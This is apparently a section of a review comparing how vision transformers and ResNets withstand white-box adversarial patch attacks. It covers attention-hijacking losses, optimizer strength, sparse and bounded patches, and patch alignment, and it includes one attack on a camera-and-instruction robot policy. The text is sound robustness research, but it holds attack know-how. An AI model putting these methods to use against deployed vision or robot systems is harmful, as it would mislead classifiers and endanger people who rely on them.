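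Fu and colleagues had a similar result with a patch covering one tile of DeiT-B. Robust accuracy was 22.1% with the classification loss alone, 63.5% when they simply added the attention loss, and 19.0% with the corrected combination. They attribute the 63.5% result to poor convergence. Pursuing attention in the wrong way can make a patch much weaker, and even the corrected combination lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points compared with the classification loss alone.

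*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) later refined the target in an attack on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Its loss compares each image with and without the patch and rewards only the increase in attention to the patch's region. This excludes attention that the region would have received anyway. The loss also penalizes increases elsewhere and requires the patch's increase to exceed the largest one outside it by a fixed margin.

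All of these attacks need a token that many queries can attend to. In deformable attention, each query samples only a few keys, so one hijacked token cannot capture every query, as *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes.

### Evidence that patches draw attention

Gu and colleagues provided the main measurements for the matched pairs of DeiT and ResNet. They computed the gradient of the predicted class with respect to every pixel of an attacked photo, which shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the prediction. They then recorded how much of the total lay inside the patch, and how often the single largest gradient did. These are the results for the wrong label that the network chose:

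| Measure | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gradient inside a 16×16 patch (0.5% of the image) | 0.55% | 2.21% | 0.38% | 1.33% |
| Share of gradient inside a 32×32 patch (2.0% of the image) | 2.08% | 6.31% | 1.31% | 4.97% |
| Largest gradient falls inside a 16×16 patch | 0.25% | 9.63% | 0.05% | 6.49% |
| Largest gradient falls inside a 32×32 patch | 0.61% | 12.53% | 0.13% | 10.16% |

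The patch's share about matches its area for ResNet-50, but for DeiT-small it is roughly four times the area of the small patch and three times that of the large one. The two kinds of network differ clearly in both pairs.

However, only about 2% of DeiT-small's gradient lies inside the small patch, and the largest value lies there in only about one case in ten. Gu and colleagues observe that most of DeiT's attention stays on the object. Yet when they derive their defense, they write that the attacked tile's attention weight is close to 1 and the others are close to zero. If that were true of every head, most of the gradient should lie inside the patch, because the clean tiles would have almost no way to influence the class token. Their measurements are more consistent with the patch capturing only part of the attention.

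Attention Rollout gave a similar result. In Gu and colleagues' examples, the patch attracted DeiT's attention but did not stand out in ResNet's averaged feature maps. The rollout maps are illustrations without a summary statistic, and the two networks again needed different methods.

Fu and colleagues compared the attention maps of DeiT-S under two attacks. Faint noise over the whole image hardly changed the maps, but Patch-Fool changed them a lot. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention loss, because the noise could alter each pixel by at most 0.003, while Patch-Fool could replace a tile completely.

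Lovisotto and colleagues plotted the keys and queries. In a typical plot, the attacked key moves away from the other keys and toward the queries, as their analysis predicts. They chose heads with a large change, so the plots show that capture happens in some heads but not how common it is.

*DRIFT* (2026) provides the most direct figures. It attacked a newer kind of model, a robot policy that reads camera images together with a written instruction, and measured the softmax weights, averaged over layers and heads. Without the patch, 1.7% of the attention from the token for "bowl" over one camera image fell on the patch's region. With the patch in place, that share was 28–33% over the first three steps of a failed attempt, although the region covered only 3.5% of the image tokens. The increase is large but still well short of the 99% in the textbook case, and it describes one word in one failed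 attempt.

### What attention maps cannot prove

A map of attention weights shows where a head takes its information from, but not how much information arrives. Each token contributes its value multiplied by its weight. When the patch has 99% of the weight, the map looks the same whether the patch's value is close to zero, so that the head outputs almost nothing, or large, so that the head passes the attacker's vector to every token.

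Fesser and colleagues found both patterns in ordinary vision transformers. In a large version of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, some heads had an attention sink on nearly 80% of images with no attacker involved. When they set a sink's value to zero in pretrained models, the final representations of the tiles hardly changed if the value was already small, but changed substantially if it was of normal size. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a related result for models that combine vision and language. In those with full attention, removing a sink among the image tokens changed the attention map but barely changed the answers.

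*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes it as a regular feature of vision transformers that a few tiles with unusually large activations take much of the attention, so strong concentration is not a sign of an attack. Researchers disagree about whether concentration makes a model fragile. *PatchGuard* (2025), which presents an anomaly detector unrelated to the 2020 defense of the same name, argues that attention spread over more tokens is harder to attack. Its supporting experiment sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely the last layer spread its attention, and the groups with wider attention were less vulnerable.

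By contrast, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links very large activations to robustness. Earlier work ties these activations to attention sinks, but the paper found them alongside robustness to adversarial noise both in vision transformers and in ResNet-18, which has no attention. When the four largest activations of a small ViT were set to zero, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 38.8%. These attacks did not use patches, so the two findings may be compatible. A sink could make a model more robust if it stays the same from image to image, but less robust if an attacker controls its content.

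A patch can also succeed without dominating an attention map or heatmap. Lovisotto and colleagues obtained wrong labels even when the last layer's attention changed very little, because the attack can work through any layer. *IAP* (2025), which makes patches that are hard to see, used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions behind a prediction. The heatmap's peak lay outside the patch in 53.7% of attacked images for ResNet-50 and in more than 70% for every other architecture tested.

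Finally, an attention map made after a successful attack can't show whether the patch caused the error by drawing attention, or misled the model through its value vectors and drew attention as a side effect. Separating the two would require running the attacked image with the clean image's attention weights, then with the attacked weights and the clean value vectors, to see which run restores the correct label.

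In the closest experiment by Lovisotto and colleagues, patches optimized only to draw attention in the first transformer layer, with no loss on the output, still made the object detector DETR miss many objects. Replacing the one targeted token with its clean version undid almost all of the damage. This is good evidence that the damage passed through that token, but the replacement restored the token's key and value together, so it doesn't separate their effects. For classifiers, Gu and colleagues base their causal claim on tests that smooth the attention weights or use a model without attention.

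## Which network fails more often under the same white-box patch attack?

Plain vision transformers fail more often than ResNets under a white-box patch attack optimized for a single image. Three research groups reported this in 2021 and 2022, using different weights, patch positions and optimizers. The gap in failure rates ranges from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points and tends to grow as the attack gets stronger.

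The main results come from patches that cover one 16×16 tile, about 0.5% of a 224×224 image:

| | Gu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Lovisotto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Models | ResNet-18 and -50, DeiT-tiny and -small | ResNet-18, -50 and -152, DeiT-Ti, -S and -B | ResNet-50, ViT-T and -B, DeiT-T and -B |
| Training | One recipe for both kinds | Published weights | Published weights |
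| Patch position | Apparently every tile in turn | A vulnerable tile, chosen for each photo | Top-left corner |
| Optimizer | 10,000 gradient steps of fixed size | 250 steps with Adam | 250 gradient steps with momentum |
| Attacked images | 19,600 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Measure | Fooling rate (lower is better) | Robust accuracy (higher is better) | Robust accuracy (higher is better) |
| ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 24.00% | 49.0% |
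| Transformers | DeiT-small 61.5% | DeiT-S 6.25% | DeiT-B 13.1%, ViT-B 0.1% |

DeiT-small and DeiT-S are the same architecture. The 6.25% comes from an attack on the classification loss alone, whereas the figures for DeiT-B and ViT-B come from attacks that also use an attention loss.

### What each comparison controls

Gu and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. Their ResNet-50 and DeiT-small share a training recipe, are similar in size, and correctly classify 78.79% and 79.85% of clean photos, respectively. They used the same attack on the classification loss against both models, and the patch fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50. In a smaller pair of models, it fooled ResNet-18 in 39.4% of cases and DeiT-tiny in 63.3%.

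The 19,600 attacked images are probably 100 photos with the patch on each of the 196 tiles, since 100 × 196 = 19,600. If so, the sample is less varied than its size suggests, but the 31-point gap is too large for the choice of photos to explain.

Fu and colleagues used published weights, so their models differ in training as well as architecture. For a ResNet, the attacker picked the tile whose pixels had the largest average gradient, and for a DeiT, the tile that received the most attention in the fifth layer. DeiT-S was 3.4 points ahead of ResNet-50 on clean photos but almost 18 points behind under attack.

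DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 when Fu and colleagues attacked the same weights with faint noise over the whole image instead of a patch. With the noise limited to 0.001 per pixel, DeiT-S kept 53.70% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.00%.

Their largest pair is an exception. When the attacker chose which single tile to attack, DeiT-B scored 22.12% and ResNet-152 scored 22.64%, a difference of 13 photos in 2,500. The gap widened with a random tile, where DeiT-B scored 24.76% and ResNet-152 scored 32.09%.

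Lovisotto and colleagues didn't match their models in size. DeiT-B has 86 million parameters, several times as many as ResNet-50. But DeiT-T has only 5 million and did even worse than DeiT-B, with a robust accuracy of 0.0%, so the difference in size probably doesn't explain the gap.

They also tested transformers that take 384×384 images. One of these, DeiT-B-384, kept at least 42.3% accuracy with the patch in the center of the image, compared with 31.1% for ResNet-50. This is weak evidence that DeiT-B-384 resists patches better, because the same 16×16 patch covered only 0.17% of its larger image and nearly three times that share of ResNet-50's.

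### More tiles, chosen labels and fewer steps

The gap persists when the attacker controls several tiles, until both networks fail almost completely:

| Number of attacked tiles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate, ResNet-50 (Gu and colleagues) | 30.6% | 59.3% | 77.1% | 87.2% |
| Fooling rate, DeiT-small | 61.5% | 95.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, ResNet-50 (Fu and colleagues) | 24.00% | 6.65% | 2.56% | 1.04% |
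| Robust accuracy, DeiT-S | 6.25% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Robust accuracy, ResNet-152 | 22.64% | 7.41% | 2.64% | 1.28% |
| Robust accuracy, DeiT-B | 22.12% | 1.32% | 0.16% | 0.04% |

Although the two groups used different weights and attacks, both found that one tile does about as much damage to DeiT-small as two tiles do to ResNet-50. In one study, the fooling rates were 61.5% for DeiT-small with one tile and 59.3% for ResNet-50 with two. In the other, the robust accuracies were 6.25% and 6.65%, respectively. The tie between DeiT-B and ResNet-152 also disappears at two tiles.

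A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label. When Gu and colleagues chose a random target for each photo, a one-tile attack succeeded against ResNet-50 in 7.4% of cases and against DeiT-small in 24.9%. The rates were 15.4% for ResNet-18 and 32.3% for DeiT-tiny.

Lovisotto and colleagues also ran a targeted attack, with the same target class for every photo. The version with momentum succeeded in 38.9% of cases against ResNet-50, 42.7% against ViT-B, 75.2% against DeiT-B and 100% against the two tiny transformers. ViT-B resisted this attack better than DeiT-B, although it was the weaker of the two in the untargeted attack. The researchers warn that some models may respond unusually to this one class, so ResNet-50's small lead over ViT-B is weak evidence that it is more robust.

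Transformers also fail in fewer attack steps. Gu and colleagues found that successful attacks took an average of 65 steps on DeiT-tiny, compared with 342 on ResNet-18, and 294 on DeiT-small, compared with 455 on ResNet-50. Each step changes a pixel by at most 2/255 of its full range, so 65 steps can change it by at most about half that range.

These averages probably understate the difference because they leave out failed attacks. They cover roughly the easiest third of cases for ResNet-50 but more than half for DeiT-small.

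### How much do the attention losses add?

The attention losses account for little of the gap in most of these comparisons. Fu and colleagues' attention loss lowered DeiT-B's robust accuracy by only about three points with one tile, and from 1.32% to 1.00% with two. It may not have helped against DeiT-S at all. They report that DeiT-S trailed ResNet-50 by 16.31 points under the full attack, but their figures imply a gap of 17.75 points with the classification loss alone.

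Lovisotto and colleagues tested attacks of increasing strength on the same models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the attention loss from that of the optimizer. These are the robust accuracies with the patch in the corner:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B | DeiT-T | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.6% | 82.0% | 69.4% | 85.0% |
| Random search | 70.8% | 57.3% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
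| Classification loss without momentum | 55.1% | 36.0% | 19.8% | 13.5% |
| Classification loss with momentum | 49.0% | 16.8% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| The same plus attention loss | not tested | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Random search, a black-box attack, changes the patch at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent gradients, each first scaled to the same length.

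Momentum alone lowers ViT-B's accuracy to about 3%, so the attention loss can lower it by at most about three more points. Momentum lowers DeiT-B's accuracy by 19.2 points, and adding the attention loss lowers it by another 3.7. The last row of the table uses the version of the attention loss that counts only the class token's query. Using the version that counts every query raised DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.3%.

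The attention loss matters more in a few settings. With the patch in the center, it lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 20.9% to 11.7%. When added to momentum, it helped the attack most against ViT-B-384, lowering accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9% with the patch in the corner. But against DeiT-B-384, which faced a patch of the same relative size, the best version of the loss lowered accuracy by only two points. In targeted attacks with momentum, the loss changed the success rate by two points or less in most cases.

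In most of these tests, the same kind of network would therefore come out ahead without the attention losses. The exception is again DeiT-B against ResNet-152 with one attacked tile, where the two tie without Fu and colleagues' loss and DeiT-B falls 3.7 points behind with it.

### Weak attacks can hide the weakness

The optimizer matters far more than the attention loss. As the attacks in the table get stronger, ResNet-50's lead over DeiT-B grows from 13.5 points under random search to 19.1 under the attack without momentum and 32.2 with momentum. Weak attacks make every model look robust, but they overstate the transformers' robustness most.

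Adding momentum to the attack can reverse the ranking. When Lovisotto and colleagues placed the patch in the center and left out momentum, DeiT-B was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50, at 44.2% versus 41.5%. With momentum, DeiT-B's accuracy fell to 20.9% and ResNet-50's to 31.1%.

Momentum made a more dramatic difference in the targeted attacks. Without it, they succeeded against DeiT-B in 14.1% of cases and against ResNet-50 in 30.7%. Adding it raised the rates to 75.2% for DeiT-B and 38.9% for ResNet-50.

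A badly chosen attention loss can also hide a transformer's weakness. In Lovisotto and colleagues' set-up, DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy under Patch-Fool's loss, more than the 49.0% that ResNet-50 kept under the ordinary loss.

Momentum may help attacks on transformers because it averages the gradient over many steps. The part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights is usually small, but averaging would make it more prominent if its direction stayed consistent while the larger part fluctuated. This explanation fits the results, but Lovisotto and colleagues didn't test it.

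Rounding errors could be another cause. Jain and Dutta (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that the softmax in each attention block can destroy gradients this way. If one attention logit exceeds another by 110, for example, the smaller attention weight is about e^−110, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The attacker's gradient through that weight then vanishes, even though a large enough change to the image would still change the weight. They found that, for many photos, the gap between the two largest logits in a normally trained ViT-B was big enough to cause such errors.

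Their remedy is to shrink the logits before computing the attack. For a ViT-B trained to resist attacks, this lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, from 61.10% to 58.01%. The attack spread faint noise over the whole image, so the result doesn't measure the effect on patch attacks. But it agrees with the momentum results, since errors of this kind make transformers look more robust than they are.

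### Why does ResNet-50 score 24% in one study and 49% in another?

Most of this 25-point difference probably comes from the position of the patch. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved it from the corner to the center, ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell 18 points, from 49.0% to 31.1%. Fu and colleagues' attacker also searched each photo for the most sensitive tile, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 24.00%, from 31.57% with a random tile.

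The weights and optimizers also differ between the studies. Fu and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifies 76.15% of clean photos correctly, and Lovisotto and colleagues' version classifies 80.6% correctly, though they were tested on different samples. Adding momentum alone lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 6 percentage points with the patch in the corner and by 10 with it in the center.

Gu and colleagues' attack failed on 69.4% of photos. Multiplying that figure by ResNet-50's clean accuracy gives a robust accuracy of about 55%, which is probably a slight overestimate but still far above the 31.57% that Fu and colleagues measured with a random tile.

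The two studies differ by about 23 points on both ResNet-50 and DeiT-small. For DeiT-small, the same conversion gives about 31% in Gu and colleagues' study, whereas Fu and colleagues measured 7.41% with a random tile. Gu and colleagues' use of DeiT's recipe to train ResNet-50 could explain only the difference for that network, because both groups used DeiT-small models trained with that recipe. A weaker attack by Gu and colleagues would explain both differences. They took 40 times as many steps as Fu and colleagues, but these were plain steps of a fixed size, and the results with momentum suggest that the choice of optimizer can matter a great deal.

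Comparing numbers from different papers is therefore risky. ResNet-50 did much better than DeiT-small in both Gu and colleagues' study and Fu and colleagues' study, but comparing DeiT-small's result from the first (about 31%) with ResNet-50's from the second (24.00%) would make the transformer look more robust.

### Did the transformers face an unfair attack?

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked the transformers with losses designed for attention, but attacked ResNet-50 only with the classification loss. A fair test might also include a loss designed for convolutional networks, such as one that rewards the abnormally large feature values that patches tend to produce in them. Such an attack could lower ResNet-50's accuracy below 49.0%.

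This objection is right about the size of the gap. It is much less convincing as an explanation of the ranking:

- Gu and colleagues used the same classification loss on both networks, and the patch still fooled DeiT-small twice as often.
- Random search uses no gradients and no knowledge of attention. It left ResNet-50 with 70.8% accuracy and the four transformers that take 224×224 images with between 18.6% and 57.3%.
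- Fu and colleagues did give the ResNets some special treatment. Choosing the tile by its gradient cost ResNet-50 7.6 points compared with a random choice, while choosing it by attention cost DeiT-S only 1.2. DeiT-S still came out far behind.

With the patch in the corner and no attention loss, a tailored attack would have to lower ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 16.8% to match DeiT-B's. That is possible, but the drop would be more than five times the improvement that momentum brought. The objection is stronger for DeiT-B and ResNet-152, because even a slightly better attack on ResNet-152 could reverse their order when one tile is attacked.

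In all three studies, the attacker still has the advantage of a patch that fits exactly over a transformer's tile, an alignment that has no equivalent in a ResNet.

### Newer models and a conflicting result

An early test on more models also found transformers more vulnerable. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde reported that ResNets kept up to about 30 percentage points more robust accuracy than transformers when the attacker controlled one tile.

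The follow-up is harder to interpret. Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, which cites work from late 2022, tested newer models on 10,000 ImageNet photos. Their attack computes the size of the gradient over each tile and picks the tile where it is largest. It then changes that tile's pixels along the gradient until the model makes an error or the steps run out. They also searched for the best attack settings for each model. The results include:

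| Model | Kind | No patch | One tile attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | Transformer with local windows | 85.11% | 73.11% |
| ConvNeXt V2-Base | Convolutional | 86.72% | 64.47% |
| ViT | Transformer | 85.03% | 59.46% |
| ResNet-101-D | Convolutional | 82.10% | 54.53% |
| BEiT-Base | Transformer pretrained on masked images | 84.69% | 54.46% |
| DeiT3-Base | Transformer with a later DeiT recipe | 83.61% | 44.87% |
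| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 80.10% | 38.33% |
| DeiT3-Small | Transformer with a later DeiT recipe | 81.46% | 21.34% |

Joshi and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that plain vision transformers are much more sensitive to patch attacks than the best current convolutional networks. ConvNeXt V2-Base beats ViT by just five points, and ResNet-50 is 21 points behind ViT. Both gaps are smaller than the spread among the DeiT3 models, which range from 21.34% to 55.27%.

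ViT's score is the most suspicious number in the table. Lovisotto and colleagues took a ViT-B from the same public model library, with almost the same clean accuracy, and reduced its accuracy to 3.1% using only the classification loss and momentum. They placed their patch in a corner, whereas Joshi and colleagues chose the tile with the largest gradient and still left ViT with 59.46%. For ResNet-50, Joshi and colleagues report 38.33%, which lies between Lovisotto and colleagues' results for the center and the corner. Their attack therefore seems to have been reasonably strong against ResNet-50 but much too weak against ViT. Their published algorithm uses plain gradient steps without momentum, which would fit this pattern.

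The results for more attacked tiles agree better with the earlier studies. Joshi and colleagues found that transformers' accuracy drops considerably with as few as four attacked tiles, and that convolutional networks generally do better when the attacker controls many. They also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found that its transformer versions were vulnerable even to a single attacked tile. Fine-tuning CLIP on a classification task helped against a few tiles, but its accuracy was close to zero once the attacker controlled more than four.

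The scores of Swin and ConvNeXt V2 may be too high for the same reason as ViT's. Swin's score has some independent support, because Gu and colleagues found Swin about as robust as convolutional networks under their own attack. Testing ConvNeXt V2 with momentum would show how much, if at all, its 64.47% is inflated.

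## Which properties of the patch change the ranking?

The ranking can change when the attacker has less control over a tile. ResNets do better than DeiTs when an attacker rewrites a whole tile, but published DeiTs do better than published ResNets when the attacker can change only a few of the tile's pixels, or can change all of them only slightly. The patch's alignment and position mostly affect the size of the gap.

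### Changing only some of a tile's pixels

In 2022 Fu and colleagues tested Sparse Patch-Fool, a version of their attack that limits how many pixels the attacker may change but not how much each one can change. The attack learns a score for each pixel along with its new value, and at every step it changes only the k pixels with the highest scores.

They state k as a share of the whole image, which has 50,176 pixels. One tile has 256. These are the robust accuracies with one attacked tile:

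| Share of image changed | Pixels changed | Share of the tile | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 10% | 68.99% | 57.01% |
| 0.10% | 50 | 20% | 59.74% | 48.96% |
| 0.30% | 151 | 59% | 26.84% | 30.69% |
| 0.40% | 201 | 78% | 16.63% | 26.52% |
| 0.50% | 251 | 98% | 7.89% | 24.00% |

DeiT-S leads by 12 points in the first row of the table and trails by 16 in the last. The order reverses when the attacker changes somewhere between 20% and 59% of the tile. DeiT-B kept its lead over ResNet-152 for longer. It was still ahead by 32.13% to 25.12% with 78% of the tile changed, and the two tied only when the attacker could change the whole tile.

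The reversal may come from how each network processes pixels. An attacker who controls 25 pixels in a transformer's tile sets only 75 of the tile's 768 numbers, and the rest still come from the photo. This limits how far the attacker can move the token, perhaps too much to give it a key that attracts attention. A ResNet's first filters cover only 7×7 pixels, so a few extreme pixels may be enough to produce large values. The reversal is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

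The ranking similarly reverses when small solid patches get wider. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* tested 300 photos with five square patches on each, varying the patches' width. With patches 4 pixels wide, DeiT kept 68.77% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 40.53%. At 8 pixels, when each patch covered a quarter of a tile's area, DeiT fell to 8.31% and ResNet-50 to 11.96%. Those two results differ by only 11 photos, but ResNet-101 kept 38.87% at the same width.

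Lovisotto and colleagues also shrank their patch, but only for transformers. DeiT-B's robust accuracy was 13.1% with a 16×16 patch, 39.2% with a 12×12 patch and 65.3% with an 8×8 patch. These figures can't rank transformers against convolutional networks because they don't include a ResNet, but they show how quickly the attack weakens once the patch no longer fills the tile.

### Spreading the same pixels over more tiles

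Fu and colleagues then kept the number of changed pixels fixed and let the attack distribute them over more tiles:

| Tiles available to the attack | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 | All 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels, DeiT-S | 68.99% | 65.99% | 65.1% | 67.79% | 65.71% | 68.99% | 68.39% |
| 25 pixels, ResNet-50 | 57.01% | 47.96% | 43.39% | 39.78% | 38.54% | 44.79% | 49.20% |
| 251 pixels, DeiT-S | 7.89% | 3.61% | 1.72% | 1.44% | 2.08% | 3.08% | 3.57% |
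| 251 pixels, ResNet-50 | 24.00% | 6.93% | 3.21% | 1.24% | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.16% |

When the attack uses 25 pixels, spreading them out barely affects DeiT-S, but ResNet-50 loses up to 18 points. With 251 pixels, ResNet-50 leads when the attack covers eight tiles or fewer. The two networks are almost level at 16 tiles, and DeiT-S is slightly ahead when there are more.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the density of changed pixels within each tile is a key factor in the ranking, but their results show that the number of tiles attacked also matters. At about 50 changed pixels per tile, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 59.74% to 48.96% when one tile is attacked (0.10% of the image changed), but trails by 7.57% to 9.46% when four tiles are attacked (0.40% changed).

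DeiT-S's lead on widely scattered pixels is also less certain than it looks. An attack that may use more tiles can leave the extra ones unchanged, so a perfect attack would never get weaker as tiles are added. Yet DeiT-S's accuracy under attack rises from 1.44% with 16 tiles to 3.57% with all 196, so the attack must have missed solutions that it could find with fewer tiles. The same problem affects ResNet-50 in the test with 25 pixels.

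*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* found the opposite ranking with 256 scattered pixels. ResNet-50 kept 13.95% accuracy and the ordinary DeiT kept 4.65%, although a DeiT trained with help from a teacher network kept 14.95%. This attack picks the pixels with the largest gradients before changing any, whereas Sparse Patch-Fool learns which pixels to change. The two attacks did similar damage to DeiT, but Sparse Patch-Fool reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.16%. The rankings could therefore differ because the first attack is weaker against ResNet-50, or because the models had different weights.

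Pixels scattered over the whole photo don't form a patch, so this disagreement has little bearing on stickers. The results for a single tile are more relevant to them.

### Changing every pixel slightly

Mild Patch-Fool lets the attacker change every pixel in the tile, but by no more than a fixed amount ε. Strictly speaking, this isn't a patch either, because the attacker can't choose the pixels freely. The test is still useful because it connects patches with faint noise, against which the same DeiTs did better. Fu and colleagues report these robust accuracies:

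| Largest change per pixel | DeiT-S, 1 tile | ResNet-50, 1 tile | DeiT-S, 4 tiles | ResNet-50, 4 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% | 28.33% | 15.02% |
| 16/255 | 60.62% | 43.71% | 7.25% | 5.85% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% | 0.64% | 2.44% |
| 64/255 | 30.77% | 29.17% | 0.00% | 1.12% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% | 0.00% | 0.41% |
| No limit | 6.25% | 24.00% | 0.00% | 1.04% |

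With one attacked tile, the ranking of transformers and convolutional networks reverses as the limit on the change to each pixel rises from 64/255 to 128/255. With four tiles, it reverses between 16/255 and 32/255, about a quarter of that strength. Limiting the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel also produced a reversal.

Removing the 64/255 limit on the patch's perturbation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by no more than about five points, but lowers DeiT-S's by another 25. In the sparse test, the last hundred pixels likewise helped the attacker much more against the transformer.

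### Why did Gu and colleagues find the opposite?

Gu and colleagues found DeiT weaker than ResNet even when the changes were too faint for people to see. They limited each pixel's change to 8/255 (printed as "8/225" in their text, apparently by mistake). In their text, the fooling rate is 11.2% for DeiT-tiny and 2.9% for ResNet-18. Their table lists 3.1% for ResNet-18 and 2.9% for ResNet-50, but the ranking is the same either way.

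The gap was small for the larger pair, with rates of 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet-50. It grew when the attacker controlled a 32×32 square, or four tiles, with rates of 38.7% and 20.9%.

To see where the conflict comes from, Fu and colleagues' accuracies can be converted into the approximate share of correctly classified photos that the attack turned into errors. With one tile and a limit of 8/255, the two studies compare as follows:

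| | Fu and colleagues (converted) | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 20% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 37% | 3.1% |
| DeiT-small | 16% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 33% | 2.9% |

Most of the conflict comes from the ResNets, whose rates are more than ten times lower in Gu and colleagues' study, while the DeiTs' rates are two to four times lower. The DeiTs had the same training recipe in both studies, so their lower rates probably reflect a weaker attack or less harmful patch positions. Only Gu and colleagues also used that recipe to train their ResNets.

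The recipe could therefore explain the conflict if it makes a ResNet much less sensitive to faint changes. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* offers some support. Its ResNet-50 did well against faint changes and was about as accurate as its DeiT on clean photos. With one attacked tile, accuracy was 67.44% for ResNet-50 and 72.42% for DeiT. With five tiles, it was 31.22% for ResNet-50 and only 6.31% for DeiT. However, it is unclear how strong this attack was, because the paper gives the limit on the changes as one gray level in one place and eight in another.

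But the patch's position could also explain the difference. Fu and colleagues attacked each ResNet on a sensitive tile, whereas Gu and colleagues apparently averaged over every tile. A ResNet is much more sensitive in some positions than in others, so patches in many of the positions Gu and colleagues averaged over may have had almost no effect on it.

When patch strength was unlimited, ResNet-50's lead over DeiT-small was about the same with either training recipe. This is also evidence against the recipe being the whole explanation, because DeiT's recipe would then have to help mainly against faint changes.

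A direct test would attack both versions of ResNet-50 on the same tiles with the same limit. Without such a test, we can conclude only that DeiTs resist faint changes better than ResNets with the published weights.

### Moving a finished patch

Alignment matters because a transformer reads the image on a fixed grid. To test whether a finished patch depends on that grid, Gu and colleagues optimized a patch for one tile, moved it without optimizing it again, and measured the fooling rate:

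| Distance moved | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels | 0.48% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 18.19% |
| 16 pixels in both directions | 0.35% | 4.97% | 0.49% | 21.23% |

Moving the patch by a single pixel makes it almost useless against either kind of network, but moving it 16 pixels, exactly onto the next tile, preserves some of its effect on the DeiTs. Gu and colleagues call the patch moved this way "highly effective". That description is reasonable for DeiT-tiny, where the patch keeps nearly half of its original fooling rate of 63.3%, but less so for DeiT-small, where it keeps only about a seventh of its original 61.5%.

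Shifting the patch by one pixel matters more than shifting it by 16 because of the linear map from tile to token. After a one-pixel shift, 240 of the patch's 256 pixels are still inside the original tile, but the map multiplies each of them by the weights meant for its neighbour. After a 16-pixel shift, the map again multiplies every pixel by its original weights. The patch's new token differs from the old one only in the vector that encodes its position, although the other tokens also change because the patch has uncovered one tile and covered another.

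Larger patches behave the same way. A 112×112 patch fooled DeiT-small in 34.5% of cases when moved by 16 pixels and in 5.25% when moved by four pixels. ResNet-50's rate was about 6% for both distances.

Fu and colleagues also moved patches from the center tile to each of the other tiles of the same photo. Across 128 photos, the patches did more damage on nearby tiles than on distant ones. This agrees with the drop between 16 and 32 pixels in Gu and colleagues' results.

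These tests measure how well a finished patch still works after it is moved. They don't show which network is safer from an attacker who knows the new position, because that attacker can optimize the patch again for that position.

### Optimizing a patch off the grid

In a separate test, Gu and colleagues placed a patch of the same size at a random position and optimized it there. It usually overlapped several tiles. The fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%.

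If every offset from the grid is equally likely, a 16×16 patch covers on average 56% of the tile it overlaps most, and the rest falls on neighbouring tiles. The attacker therefore rarely controls a whole token at the input, which fits Gu and colleagues' explanation that an unaligned patch is less able to mislead attention.

They report that DeiT remained more vulnerable than ResNet, but they don't give the ResNet's rate at these positions. A ResNet doesn't cut its input into 16×16 tiles, so its rate may be close to the 30.6% they measured for ResNet-50 with aligned patches. In that case, losing the alignment would remove about 14 points of the 31-point gap between the two networks.

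Dividing a patch among tiles does not always put the attacker at a disadvantage. Sparse Patch-Fool's attack on DeiT-S was stronger when it used 251 pixels across four tiles instead of one. That attacker could pick the best pixels anywhere in four highly ranked tiles, whereas an attacker who places a solid square at a random position cannot choose which pixels to change.

Unaligned patches are more relevant to printed stickers, because nobody can place a sticker with pixel precision in a camera's view. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) therefore trained patches to work at random positions.

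### Corner or center?

Gu and colleagues mapped the fooling rate for each patch position. Patches were most effective against ResNet-18 near the center of the image, but about equally effective everywhere against DeiT-tiny. ResNet-50 and DeiT-small differed in the same way.

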